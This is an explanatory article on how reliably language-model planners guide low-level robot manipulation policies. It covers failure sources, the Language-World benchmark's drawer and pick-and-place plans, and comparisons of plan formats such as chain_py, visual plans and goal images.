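# How reliable are language-model plans for guiding low-level robot control policies?

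## Plans, policies and the points where a plan can fail

In many robots that handle objects, one model plans and another moves the arm. The planner is usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question) or a vision-language model, which also accepts images. It takes an instruction such as "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" and writes out steps in text or code. Several times a second, the low-level policy takes in the latest camera images and the current step, and outputs a small movement of the arm or gripper. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, count SayCan as an early milestone of this approach. In SayCan, a language model chose from a robot's existing skills based on how relevant each was to the instruction and how feasible it was in the scene. A current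 example is Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans multi-step tasks and, as Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, passes the motor work to a separate model.

A skill is a short reusable behaviour, such as "close the gripper", which engineers either script by hand or train a network to perform. A subgoal is an intermediate result specified in the plan. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long tabletop tasks, each subgoal is a single pick-and-place, so the instruction about the carrot and the spoon splits into two. Conditioning a policy means giving it an extra input, such as a plan, that can affect which action it chooses. The input may also have no effect, which causes much of the trouble described below.

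Many policies are trained by behavioural cloning. People record demonstrations, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network is trained to reproduce the recorded actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model trained further on robot data to output actions when given images and an instruction.

### Why put a plan in between

A VLA accepts instructions in plain language, so it could be given the whole task without a planner. This works for short tasks. In *LADDER*'s simulations, policies that received the full instruction completed 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal, 26.9% with two and none with five. The policies' training demonstrations mostly cover short tasks, and nobody can record a demonstration for every combination of subgoals. A planner avoids this problem by calling on skills the policy already has, one after another. *What Matters in Orchestrating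 Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that even a simple planner raised success on long simulated tasks from about 25% to 41%, while success on short tasks stayed at 70%.

Plans may also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. In *Conditionally Combining Robot Skills using Large Language Models*, Zentner and Ichter (2023) trained policies to follow generated plans. With 100 demonstrations of each of ten base tasks and one demonstration of the target task, they got at least some success on every task in their benchmark. Another reason they give for using plans is that a person can read and correct the text before the robot moves.

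### The two levels as a formula

Hu and colleagues write the arrangement as two probability distributions. Call the task instruction $I$, the current observation $o_t$, and the observations so far $o_{\le t}$. The planner draws a command $l$, and the policy then draws an action $a$:

$$l \sim \pi_{\text{plan}}(l \mid o_{\le t}, I), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{act}}(a \mid o_t, l)$$

Both draws involve chance. The same planner can write a different command on a second request, and the same policy can move differently under the same command. Adding up over every command that the planner might issue gives the behaviour of the whole robot:

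$$\pi(a \mid o_{\le t}, I) = \sum_{l} \pi_{\text{act}}(a \mid o_t, l)\; \pi_{\text{plan}}(l \mid o_{\le t}, I)$$

If $\pi_{\text{act}}$ produces the same actions for every $l$, it can be factored out of the sum. The remaining terms, the planner's probabilities, add up to one, so the planner has no effect on the robot's behaviour, even though the system nominally has two levels.

Planners are slow, so the policy takes many actions on each command, and the system needs a rule for when to return control to the planner. Hu and colleagues compared a fixed timer, a detector that checks whether the subgoal is complete, and the planner's estimate of how long each command will take. The detector did consistently well, though it had access to simulator data that a real robot would lack. The planner's estimates did worst, probably because the policy takes a different amount of time on each attempt.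 *LADDER* includes a more easily obtained signal from the robot's body, the gripper opening after it has stayed closed for a while.

How a system decides that a subgoal is done matters a good deal. Hansen and Xu rank knowing when a task is done among the hardest problems in robotics, and in *LADDER* the systems that moved on without checking left 32.6% to 43.4% of subgoals unfinished.

### A plan for opening a drawer

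Some plans include rules for switching between skills. Zentner and Ichter query the language model only once per task, before the robot starts, to obtain a conditional plan. This plan is a set of pairs $(c_i, k_i)$, where skill $k_i$ should be active when condition $c_i$ holds. Their plan for opening a drawer, one of 50 tasks in the simulated benchmark Language-World, has five pairs.

| Condition of the gripper | Skill |
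|---|---|
| closed and not near the handle | open the gripper |
| not near the handle | move the gripper above the drawer handle |
| above the handle | move the gripper down around the drawer handle |
| open and around the handle | close the gripper |
| closed and around the handle | pull the drawer open |

If the arm starts away from the handle with its fingers shut, the top row applies and the gripper opens. The arm then moves above the handle and comes down until the fingers sit on either side of it. The fingers close, and the arm pulls. A separate module checks the conditions again at every step, so the rows don't have to run in a fixed order. If the handle slips free and the gripper ends up closed and away from it, the top row applies again and the robot starts over.

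The plan's conditions can overlap. A closed gripper far from the handle satisfies both of the top two conditions, so opening and moving are both active, and whatever executes the plan has to choose between them or blend them.

### Five places where failure can enter

If the drawer stays shut, the planner's output may have broken the required format. Software that reads a conditional plan looks for a condition and a skill, and it can't run a reply that mixes the two in a loose paragraph. Engineering can largely prevent such format errors, though this doesn't make the steps themselves any better. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model at each position to symbols of the right type, so that every plan is valid in form. The software in *ADM-Planner* (2026) rejects invalid output before it reaches the robot.

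A well-formed step can still name a skill the robot lacks or an object that isn't there. A robot can't carry out "Turn the key" if it has no turning skill or if the drawer in front of it has no lock. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists cases from generated robot code, including a reference to a `drawer` that did not exist and a call to a picking function with an argument the function does not accept.

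A plan can also fail when every step is legal but the steps are wrong or incomplete. If the drawer plan omits "close the gripper", the arm arrives at the handle with open fingers and no active row. *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives the example of a robot that ruins its task by successfully closing a cabinet before putting the object inside. Planners also call for actions that the body can't perform at that point. In the *SIMMER* (2026) tests, this was the main source of immediate failures, as when a model ordered the agent to grab an egg while the agent was already holding a bowl. References to nonexistent objects made up only a small share.

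*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured these planning errors side by side. On 100 household tasks in the BEHAVIOR simulator, GPT-4o's action sequences never broke the format and invented a name in 1% of cases, but left out a necessary step in 36%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from the same year, left out a necessary step in 6%. Both models are old now and the rates will have changed, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that the errors software can catch by inspecting the text were the rare ones. Advancing to the next subgoal too early also counts as a planning error, because the steps that reach the policy are then incomplete even if the written plan was right.

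The fourth possibility is that the plan was sound but had no effect on the robot's actions. A policy usually receives camera images, and often the original instruction, along with the plan. Xie and colleagues point out that training does not force the network to use the plan if those other inputs already predict the demonstrated action. For example, if every demonstration with a drawer in view ends with the drawer open, the policy can reproduce the data by pulling whenever a drawer is in view. In Xie and colleagues' baseline, erasing the target positions from the plan had little effect on task success.

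A policy can also respond to a command but follow it incorrectly. *APT* (2026) reports 20 trials of chained tasks with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. All 20 failed because of language errors. In 12, the policy carried out the wrong subtask or switched subtasks at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it mistook which target the instruction meant.

Finally, the policy may follow a good plan but fail physically, for example by missing the object or losing its grip on a handle. *PACE-Bench* (2026) sorts failed episodes by the stage at which they failed. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, had 110 failures, and in 29.1% of them it did not get past approaching or touching the object. π0.5 had only 10 failures, none of them that early. Three came at the grasp, five came at placing or inserting, and two fitted no stage. Most of these failures were physical, whereas π0.5's failures in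 the other test were all about language. The weak point seems to shift with the task, and presumably with the data used for further training, so a diagnosis from one benchmark may not hold on another.

### Why one success rate cannot separate them

A success rate measures only the left-hand side of the combined formula, and many pairings of planner and policy produce the same rate. In 2024, Li and colleagues complained that the field's final success rates do not show which ability a system lacks.

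*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot that drives between workspaces. Its VLA completes 80% of single-skill tasks, but success falls to 19% when a planner is added and tasks have 2 to 15 subtasks. These figures do not show whether the planner caused the drop, because a chain of seven steps that each succeed 80% of the time, with no retries, would finish only 21% of the time even under a flawless plan.

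Wang and colleagues therefore examined each of the 81 failed episodes to find the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. They attributed 21.0% of the failures to planning, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 53.1% to manipulation.

A high success rate can also make a plan seem more useful than it was. Xie and colleagues found that the plan's target positions had almost no effect in one baseline, yet that baseline completed more than 90% of the long tasks in LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark.

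Classifying failures after they happen helps, within limits. Three reviewers in the study by Wang and colleagues agreed unanimously on 26 of 30 sampled episodes, which is respectable, but *PACE-Bench* could not classify between 14.5% and 25.7% of each policy's failures. *WorldFailBench* uses an "indeterminate" label when, for example, the moment of contact is hidden, and its labels describe what the robot visibly did without establishing why the policy did it. If an arm reaches past a drawer handle, the video looks the same whether the arm is clumsy or is acting on something other than its command.

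Experiments can better separate the plan's effect from the policy's by holding part of the chain fixed. If reliable scripted skills execute the plan, most of the remaining failures come from the plan. Comparing the written steps with a reference answer tests the plan without the robot. Swapping the planner while keeping the same policy shows how much the planner contributes. Changing the plan while keeping the images and the policy's random noise the same shows whether the policy responds to the plan.

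A plan is usable if it completes the task when a stated set of skills or a stated policy executes it, so the standard also depends on the design. The five rows for the drawer could be usable with scripted skills but not with a VLA whose training never included a phrase like "down around the drawer handle".

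## Running generated plans with scripted skills

When a plan run with scripted skills fails, engineers can attribute the failure to the plan only if the skills themselves work. They can check the skills by having a person decide when each one should run.

In 2023, Zentner and Ichter, working with Ryan Julian and Gaurav Sukhatme, built a test of this kind in the study that produced the drawer plan above. Their benchmark, Language-World, let them run plans from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 without training a robot policy. All three models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The benchmark's design is less dated, and its weaknesses affect any test that judges plans by running them.

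### Fifty tasks and thirty skills

Language-World adds language to *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a robot-learning benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated arm at a table. The tasks range from reaching for a point in space to hammering a screw, dunking a basketball and dragging a box with a stick. Each action is four numbers, three that move the gripper and one that opens or closes its fingers. None of them rotates the wrist, so the arm has to turn a dial by pushing against it. An episode usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

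Ten of the tasks form a standard subset called MT10. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) lists them as reaching, pushing, picking and placing, opening a door, opening and closing a drawer, pressing a button from above, inserting a peg from the side, and opening and closing a window. (The 2019 paper has a box-opening task in place of window-closing, although its own table of 50 tasks contains no such task.)

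For each of the 50 tasks, Zentner and Ichter wrote a one-sentence description, such as "push the button on the coffee machine". They also wrote a function that takes a phrase like "the gripper is around the puck" and returns whether it is currently true. The function can check 13 geometric relations, including "near", "left of", "in front of" and "below". It can check them between any two objects in a task, counting the gripper and fixed objects such as walls. It can also check whether an object is touching the table or whether the gripper is closed, and it accepts negations and simple combinations, such as "open and not above the puck".

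The function reads positions directly from the simulator, so it needs no camera. It is an oracle, a stand-in that uses information a real robot would not have. When a run fails, vision errors therefore cannot be the cause.

The last part of the setup is a set of 30 scripted skills. Meta-World supplies hand-written controllers for its tasks, and Zentner and Ichter extracted pieces of them and gave each piece a short description, such as "put the gripper above the drawer handle". The ten MT10 tasks yielded 30 skills because most tasks need more than one, although some tasks share skills. Each skill is a stateless linear controller, which computes the next movement from the current positions by a simple formula and keeps no memory of earlier steps. All 50 tasks arrange their observations the same way, which is presumably why a skill from one task can at least run in any other.

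Zentner and Ichter checked the skills by pairing them with conditions by hand. With this mapping, the skills completed all ten MT10 tasks more than 90% of the time, even though object and goal positions changed between episodes. This check is the basis for blaming the plan rather than the skills when a run fails, but they report no equivalent check for the other 40 tasks.

### The prompt

Zentner and Ichter wrote a plan by hand for each of the ten MT10 tasks and put three of these plans at the start of every prompt as examples for the language models. One was the plan for picking up a puck and placing it, because many tasks need the skills it contains. The other two came from the tasks whose one-sentence descriptions were closest in spelling to the new task's description. The researchers never included a plan for the new task itself, since the model could have repeated it. The prompt ended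 with the new task's name and description, written in the same notation as the examples, and the model continued from there.

The pick-and-place plan begins with a list of four steps: put the gripper above the puck, lower it around the puck, close it, and move the puck to the goal. Four pairs follow, each made up of a condition and a skill. In the last pair, the robot moves the puck to the goal if the gripper is closed and above the puck. This condition is only indirect evidence of a grasp, but according to a comment in the plan, the robot will just go back to an earlier step if the grasp fails. The examples therefore supplied a way to recover from mistakes as well as a vocabulary.

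Each model received four requests for every task in each of nine formats, which produced 1,800 plans per model and 5,400 in total.

The choice of examples probably made some tasks much easier than others. In Meta-World's table, the descriptions of the two window tasks differ by one word, "open" or "close". If Language-World's sentences are as similar, a prompt for one window task contained a finished plan for the other. A prompt for hammering a screw could not contain such a similar example, because none of the ten hand-written plans used a tool.

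### Matching the text to skills

The models replied in free text, but Language-World can run only several hundred supported queries and the 30 skills. For formats that resembled code, a search-and-replace rule turned a call such as `robot.place("gripper above puck")` into the phrase "place the gripper above the puck". Zentner and Ichter then replaced each condition with the nearest supported query, and each skill with the scripted skill whose description was nearest.

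They measured nearness by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. They also tried comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase. Edit distance worked well enough, they judged, because all three models followed the expected format fairly consistently.

Edit distance compares spelling, though, which is a poor guide to meaning once the wording changes much. Suppose a plan contains the condition "the gripper is on top of the puck". Here are its edit distances from four other phrases that the function could plausibly support.

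| Candidate query | Edits needed |
|---|---|
| the gripper is above the puck | 8 |
| the gripper is below the puck | 8 |
| the gripper is near the puck | 8 |
| the gripper is not above the puck | 7 |

The negated phrase is nearest, so with these candidates the robot would act on the opposite of the plan's condition. Skills can be mismatched in the same way. "Raise the gripper" is three edits from "close the gripper" and five from "open the gripper", so unless the list holds a better match, an instruction to lift becomes an instruction to close. The procedure also has no stated cut-off for rejecting a phrase, so even a skill with no counterpart among the 30 is converted into one of them. These examples are constructed, and Zentner and Ichter published no error rate for the matching, so readers can't tell from the paper how often it changed a plan's meaning.

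After the matching, the run proceeded in episodes of 500 steps. The paper does not specify how the scripted runs chose between skills when conditions overlapped, which can happen in both the hand-written pick-and-place plan and the drawer plan.

### Five to ten more tasks

The language models produced usable plans for about 5 to 10 of the 40 tasks outside MT10, which had no hand-written plans, when each model wrote in the format that suited it best. Zentner and Ichter give one range for all three models and do not say what success rate a task needed to be counted.

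The missing definition matters because they present the results as a cumulative curve over tasks. Let $s_i$ be the success rate on task $i$. For any threshold $x$, the number of tasks on which the robot succeeded at least that often is

$$N(x) = \#\{\, i : s_i \ge x \,\}$$

A standard cumulative distribution counts the tasks at or below a threshold, which gives much the same information in reverse. Either way, the number of tasks counted as solved depends on the threshold chosen.

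One model's plans might succeed 95% of the time on 10 tasks, 60% of the time on 5 more, and never on the other 35. The number of tasks on which it meets the threshold is then 15 at a threshold of 50% and 10 at a threshold of 90%. If a second model succeeds 95% of the time on 13 tasks and never on the other 37, its count is 13 at both thresholds. The first model therefore ranks higher at 50% and lower at 90%, although the two models' average success rates over the 50 tasks are almost identical, at 25.0% and 24.7%.

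This kind of curve also doesn't show which tasks were solved. Two models with the same count may have solved different tasks, and the extra 5 to 10 could be similar to the MT10 tasks, such as closing a door, or quite different. Similar tasks seem more likely, given where the skills came from, but we can't confirm that from the curve.

For comparison, the best single policy that Yu and colleagues trained on all 50 Meta-World tasks had an average success rate of 38.5%. If all ten MT10 tasks count as solved, another 5 to 10 would bring the plans to 30–40% of the 50 tasks, with no training on the robot. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average success rate and the second is the share of tasks solved, and because the plans relied on scripted skills and perfect perception. The result is still respectable for text generated from three examples.

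Zentner and Ichter were less positive, writing among their work's limitations that many of the generated plans were "low quality" despite the variety of formats and the repeated requests. They did not define the term or report what share of the plans were bad. The models mostly kept to the expected format, so the complaint is probably about the plans' content, such as missing steps or conditions that become true at the wrong time.

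### Other reasons for a failed run

The number of solved tasks cannot supply the missing share of bad plans. To see why, call a plan sound if its steps would complete the task when carried out exactly as written. Let $q$ be the share of generated plans for a task that are sound, and let $r$ be the rate at which a sound plan succeeds after the text matching and with the available skills. If unsound plans never succeed, the observed success rate is

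$$s = q\,r$$

For an MT10 task, the check with the hand-made mapping suggests that $r$ is above 0.9, if the text matching adds no errors. An observed success rate of 60% would then mean that between 60% and 67% of the plans were sound. Outside MT10, $r$ could be as low as zero. If no combination of the 30 skills can complete a task, $s$ is zero whatever the value of $q$.

Scripts can also solve the 40 other tasks. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) tested Meta-World's complete scripted controllers over 100 episodes. With 200 steps per episode, success rates passed 90% on all 50 tasks. With 150 steps, only 42 tasks passed that mark, and removing a nut from a peg succeeded just half the time. Language-World's 500 steps should therefore be enough. But those controllers include movements written for each task, while the 30 skills come only from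 the MT10 tasks, so a task that its own script solves can still need a movement that the 30 skills lack.

Even a complete script can fail from some starting positions. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) reports that Meta-World's controller for closing a box fails on 6 of 50 layouts. For each type of task, the study used only the first 30 layouts that the script had solved, and it chose them before testing any model. A test of generated plans could similarly run a hand-written plan from every starting position and drop the positions where it fails. This would require a hand-written plan for each task, however, and Zentner and Ichter wrote ten such plans.

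Replacing the scripts with a learned policy would make the problem worse. In *JevVLA* (2026), both the baseline and the adapted version of a VLA opened the drawer in every trial but turned the dial in only 36% of trials. Written plans tested with either version would fail far more often on the dial than on the drawer, and most of the difference might be unrelated to the plans.

Errors can also make a plan look better than it is. The matching may turn a clumsy phrase into exactly the right skill, and constantly rechecking the conditions can let a plan succeed even if its steps are in the wrong order. Some unsound plans therefore probably succeed, contrary to the assumption behind the formula, and a completed task does not prove that the plan was right as written.

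### Later tests

Some later systems do not match plan steps to skills by spelling. In *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025), a language model reads each step of the plan and picks the most suitable skill and its settings, and another reviews the logs and the final state. A language model is much less likely than edit distance to confuse "on top of" with "not above". However, it also makes the system a less reliable test of plans, because the matching model can repair a bad step or spoil a good one.

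An easier improvement is to score the choice of skills separately from the physical result. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot that moves objects out of its way to reach a goal. The robot completed 30 of 35 trials in familiar kinds of scene. One failure came from a wrong sequence of skills, and the other four came from badly chosen target positions or from the movement itself. The sequence was therefore nearly always right, which readers could not have inferred from the overall success rate of 86%. Language-World's published results don't score the two separately, so the effect of its "low quality" plans can't be distinguished from the effects of missing skills and faulty matching.

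No one appears to have rerun the Language-World comparison with newer models. The most similar recent study, *Alpha* (2026), used a different set-up and found that a language model and a scripted planner did equally well except when the experimenters corrupted the planner's output. Current models would very probably write better plans than GPT-3 did, but their scores might improve less than their plans, because even a perfect planner can complete only the tasks for which the 30 skills suffice.

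Anyone attempting a rerun would also have to choose a version of Meta-World carefully. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), which Zentner co-wrote, describes numerous undocumented changes to the benchmark. In one of them, new reward functions (the formulas that score a robot's progress during training) overwrote the old ones. One learning method, PaCo, averaged 26.2% on MT10 with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new. Scripted skills don't use rewards, so this change would not affect them. A change to object positions or to the arm's movement could, because the skills compute every movement from coordinates. A sensible first step would be to repeat the check with the hand-made mapping and confirm that all ten MT10 tasks still succeed more than 90% of the time.

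## Comparing plan formats

The five steps of the drawer plan could have been written as a paragraph of prose, a numbered list or a short program. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, also includes systems in which the planner gives the policy a target in the camera image or a generated picture of the goal instead of sentences.

Changing the format can change a robot's success in two ways. The planner may write better steps in one notation than in another, and the policy may carry out the same steps better in one notation than in another. Let $p_f(m)$ be the probability that a planner asked for format $f$ produces a plan with content $m$. Let $v_f(m)$ be the rate at which the policy completes the task when it receives that content in that format. The overall success rate is

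$$S(f) = \sum_m p_f(m)\, v_f(m)$$

and the gap between two formats $f$ and $g$ splits into two sums:

$$S(f) - S(g) = \sum_m \big[p_f(m) - p_g(m)\big]\, v_g(m) \;+\; \sum_m p_f(m)\, \big[v_f(m) - v_g(m)\big]$$

The first sum is the planner's share of the gap, and the second is the policy's. An experiment that changes the format for the planner and the policy at once measures only the total gap. The split also assumes that both formats can express the same content, which is sometimes false. For example, an ordinary sentence can't describe a path across a table as exactly as a list of pixels can.

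### Plans written as code

Language models were writing robot plans as programs by 2022. According to Song and colleagues, the prompt in *Code as Policies* listed functions for perception and control, and the model wrote a program that called them. *ProgPrompt* (2022) used programs with assertions, which check that a condition holds before the next step runs. If an assertion fails, the program makes a correction first.

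Song and colleagues argue that prose plans often lack the precision a robot needs, whereas programs have explicit conditions and can combine smaller pieces. They also warn that a generated program may contain invalid operations or an unsafe sequence of actions.

Plans in stricter notations can be partly checked before the robot moves. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, every action has stated preconditions and effects, so software can test whether a plan is consistent. But the stated effects may be wrong. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that the check's reliability is limited by how well the formal description matches the physical environment.

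### Nine formats with the same skills

Zentner and Ichter used plan formats that resembled code, but they did not run any code. All nine of their formats used the same scripted skills, so format could affect what the robot did only through how phrases were matched to skills.

With PaLM 2, plans in the worst format could "barely perform 3 tasks", while plans in the best format could "reliably perform 15". The model, the task descriptions, the skills and the content of the example plans were the same for every format.

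The same skills had reliably completed all ten MT10 tasks with hand-made conditions. A format that barely completed three tasks must therefore have failed on at least seven of those ten, and the plans or the matching caused those failures.

"Barely" and "reliably" imply different success thresholds, and neither is quantified. Applying the stricter threshold to both formats would not shrink the gap, because the worst format would have solved at most three tasks. Choosing the best of nine formats on the same tasks used to score it inflates its score a little, but luck is unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 15 tasks.

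### How chain_py works

The best format for PaLM 2 was `chain_py`. It combines Python-like notation with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. The hand-written plan for picking up a puck has these parts:

| Part of the plan | Pick-and-place example | Passed on to the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening comment | the task's name and a one-sentence description | No |
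| Function heading | `def pick_place(robot):` | No |
| Numbered steps | "Put gripper above puck", then three more | No |
| Comment before a pair | the reason for the step, such as not bumping the puck | No |
| Condition | `if check("the robot's gripper is not above the puck"):` | Yes |
| Skill call | `robot.place("gripper above puck")` | Yes |

In this format, the model first outlines the whole task in a few short steps. It then goes through the task again in more detail, writing an explanatory comment before each condition and skill. For example, the call that closes the gripper follows a comment that an open gripper near the puck may be able to grab it. The last call follows a comment that the gripper has closed and the puck is still near, so the grasp may have worked.

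The software keeps only the conditions and skill calls, and never runs the code. The numbered steps and comments can help only by influencing what the model writes next.

Language-World keeps rechecking the four conditions, so the robot can try again after a failed grasp. Running the code as an ordinary Python program would test them only once, from top to bottom, so a failed grasp would end the attempt.

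The parsed version can also express less than real code. Zentner and Ichter compare it to a single switch statement, which chooses one branch from a list. The parsed version has no loops, counters or memory, so it could not represent an instruction to press a button three times unless the number of presses was visible in the scene.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Models may plan better in a notation that resembles their training text. Zentner and Ichter suggest this is why GPT-3.5 did best with a different format, `basic_py_md`. GPT-3.5's developers had fine-tuned it on text in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and blocks of code.

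The reasoning in `chain_py` may matter more than its resemblance to Python. The model outlines the task first, so the outline is already in its context when it chooses the first condition. Alternatively, the gain may come from the software that converts plans into skill descriptions, if it converts some formats more reliably and so loses fewer good plans.

The experiment weakens the conversion explanation but doesn't rule it out. The models mostly kept to the expected formats, and if some formats were simply easier to convert, the same one should have worked best for every model, which it didn't. However, a phrase in the right format can still match the wrong skill.

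This comparison can't separate the effect of notation familiar from training text from the effect of reasoning through intermediate steps, because `chain_py` has both. The name `basic_py_md` suggests a format without the outline. If so, GPT-3.5 did best without the outline, which would count against the claim that reasoning always helps. To separate the two effects, a test would need to give each model the same notation with and without the numbered steps and comments. Zentner and Ichter don't discuss such a test.

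Conversion could matter more with other models. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems stated in ordinary language, counted the plans that departed from the requested notation. On the hardest version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, OpenAI's o3 departed from it in 3% of plans and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did so in four of the five problem types, but did so in 70% to 81% of its plans for household tasks. The rates for these 2025 models are surely out of date, but they show how much the difficulty of the same request can vary between models and tasks.

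Cleaner evidence that notation changes what a planner writes comes from web tasks, not robotics. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared plans in free prose and in PDDL with plans that people had written for the same tasks. It found that 60.6% of the prose steps and 67.7% of the PDDL steps corresponded to a human step. No policy had yet acted on the plans, so the gap comes entirely from the planner. The prose plans often left out implicit requirements or committed to low-level details that might not hold. Agreement with a person's steps doesn't guarantee that a plan works, and the seven-point gap is small next to the one in Language-World.

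### Newer models and the choice of template

A model much stronger than PaLM 2 might write equally good plans in any notation. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on several simulated benchmarks. Each model wrote a control program in advance, either as free-form Python or by filling in one of five templates. The templates included PDDL, behaviour trees (branching structures of checks and actions) and condition–action rules, which closely resemble the conditional plans in Language-World.

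On average, the templates raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They lowered it by 5.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The best format therefore still depends on the model, though the choice of format affects success far less than it did for PaLM 2.

Lai and colleagues conclude that templates guide weaker programmers and restrict stronger ones. That fits the difference between Gemini and the two Claude models, but it fits the difference between the Claude models less well, because Opus is the stronger of the two and lost less with templates than Sonnet did. The rule is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

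These programs did run, so a template could help by preventing coding mistakes as well as by improving the steps. The figures also describe first drafts, before the models revised them in response to trial runs. Four rounds of revision raised success from 50.3% to 88.9% in Lai and colleagues' results, so a team with time to test its programs probably has less reason to worry about the template.

A related choice, whether the program checks what is happening as it runs, matters more. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on a benchmark of memory tasks, programs that read live images and the robot's state did far better than fixed sequences of steps. A format may therefore be valuable partly because it prompts the model to write conditions. The `chain_py` examples did this in every pair.

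### Language, image locations and goal images

Text and code are both written formats. In *VLA-OS*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared language plans with two kinds of visual plan. They trained the robot's networks on each kind, so the policy had a chance to learn the format.

The language plan lists the task, the overall plan, the current subtask and the next movement, with reasons for the last two. It also gives the gripper's position and the boxes around objects. The visual plan uses special symbols that stand for regions of the image to mark object boxes, the gripper's path and the part of an object to act on. A goal-image plan is a generated picture of the scene a short time ahead.

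To make the comparison fair, Gao and colleagues used the same small vision-language model in every version. Its language part has half a billion parameters, and they kept each added module to about 5% of the model's size. They trained every version on 50 demonstrations of each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Long, the long-task part of the LIBERO benchmark.

The experiments also varied how the plan guided the robot's actions. In one arrangement, the network learned to produce plans during training but skipped them when the robot ran. In another, a single network wrote the plan, and its action module then worked from the network's internal signals. In the last, a planner network passed the finished plan to a separate policy network. A version without planning succeeded 66.0% of the time.

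| Use of the plan | Language | Visual | Goal image | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training exercise only | 68.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| One network plans, then acts | 60.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 50.7% |
| Separate planner and policy | 63.5% | 69.0% | 71.7% | 74.2% |

With a separate planner and policy, language plans lowered performance by 2.5 points compared with using no plan, while visual plans raised it by 3.0 points and goal images by 5.7. Gao and colleagues conclude that visually grounded plans are generally better than language plans. They also found that visually grounded plans take less time and computation, because the network has to generate a language plan one token at a time.

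The middle row is an exception to their conclusion. When one network planned and then acted, visual plans scored 8 points lower than language plans. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results of this arrangement to accumulated errors. A plan can be about 2,000 symbols long, compared with 8 for the action, and the action module in this version receives no raw image that it could use to correct a mistake. Whether or not that explanation is right, the ranking of formats depends on how the plan is connected to the policy.

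Some of the smaller gaps may also be noise. If each percentage comes from 600 attempts (20 at each of ten tasks with each of three saved versions of the network), its standard error is about 1.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two percentages is about 2.7 points. The 8.2-point gap between language and goal images in the bottom row is about three times that, and the 5.5-point gap between language and visual plans is about twice. The 2.5-point loss from language plans could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because these estimates leave out the variation between training runs.

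The language plans contained positions and boxes, so a lack of spatial detail probably doesn't explain the result. The visual plan's advantage may come from how it encodes locations, or from the absence of several sentences of reasoning that the policy has to learn to ignore. Gao and colleagues leave the question open.

### Whether planning or control is harder

Gao and colleagues also scored the planner and the policy separately. They divided each LIBERO-Long task into subtasks and reset the simulator to the start of each one. In the first test, they marked the planner's output as right or wrong. In the second, they gave the policy a correct plan and recorded whether it completed the subtask. The second test removes the planner's errors, so any difference between formats in its results comes from the policy.

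In one study, the policy followed visually grounded plans more easily than language plans. This part of the effect of plan format comes from the policy, so it would remain even if the planner never made a mistake.

They also concluded that learning to act is harder than learning to plan on LIBERO, whichever format the plan takes. Their scores for language plans don't support this, since planning was, if anything, slightly harder. With a separate planner and policy, the planner was right at 81% of the subtask starting points, and the policy completed 84% of subtasks when it had the correct plan.

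The robot completed 63.5% of whole tasks, more than the two scores would suggest. If planning and acting failed independently, and every planning error made the subtask fail, the robot would complete $0.81 \times 0.84 = 68\%$ of subtasks. A task with two subtasks would then succeed 46% of the time, and longer tasks less often. Many wrong plans were presumably harmless, perhaps because the policy also received features of the images and the instruction and could sometimes succeed without a correct plan. Gao and colleagues show one case in which the robot acted correctly despite small errors in its plan.

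### A person restricted to one style of command

A policy can follow only the kinds of command that appeared in its training. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) on several styles of command at once. The researchers started with about 38,000 ordinary task labels in Bridge, a set of recordings from a real robot arm, and used automatic labelling to expand them into nearly two million commands. During training, they paired each frame with one of its commands, chosen at random. They call policies trained this way Steerable Policies.

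To learn what such a policy could do with a very good planner, Chen and colleagues replaced the planner with a person. The person watched the real robot and typed new commands, clicking on the camera image to supply coordinates, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands. In some trials the person could use only one style of command, while in others they could use any style or mixture of styles.

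| Style | Example | Where it worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" | familiar parts of a task; never the best style |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" | familiar parts of a task; never the best style |
| Motion | "move left" | tasks about spatial relations; best single style overall |
| Gripper trace | move through a list of pixels | objects whose names were missing from the training data |
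| Point | grasp at a given pixel | objects whose names were missing from the training data |

No single style was best everywhere. When the person could choose any style, the robot completed nearly 100% of the tasks. The policy was therefore capable of the movements it needed, and much of the difficulty was finding a command to produce them.

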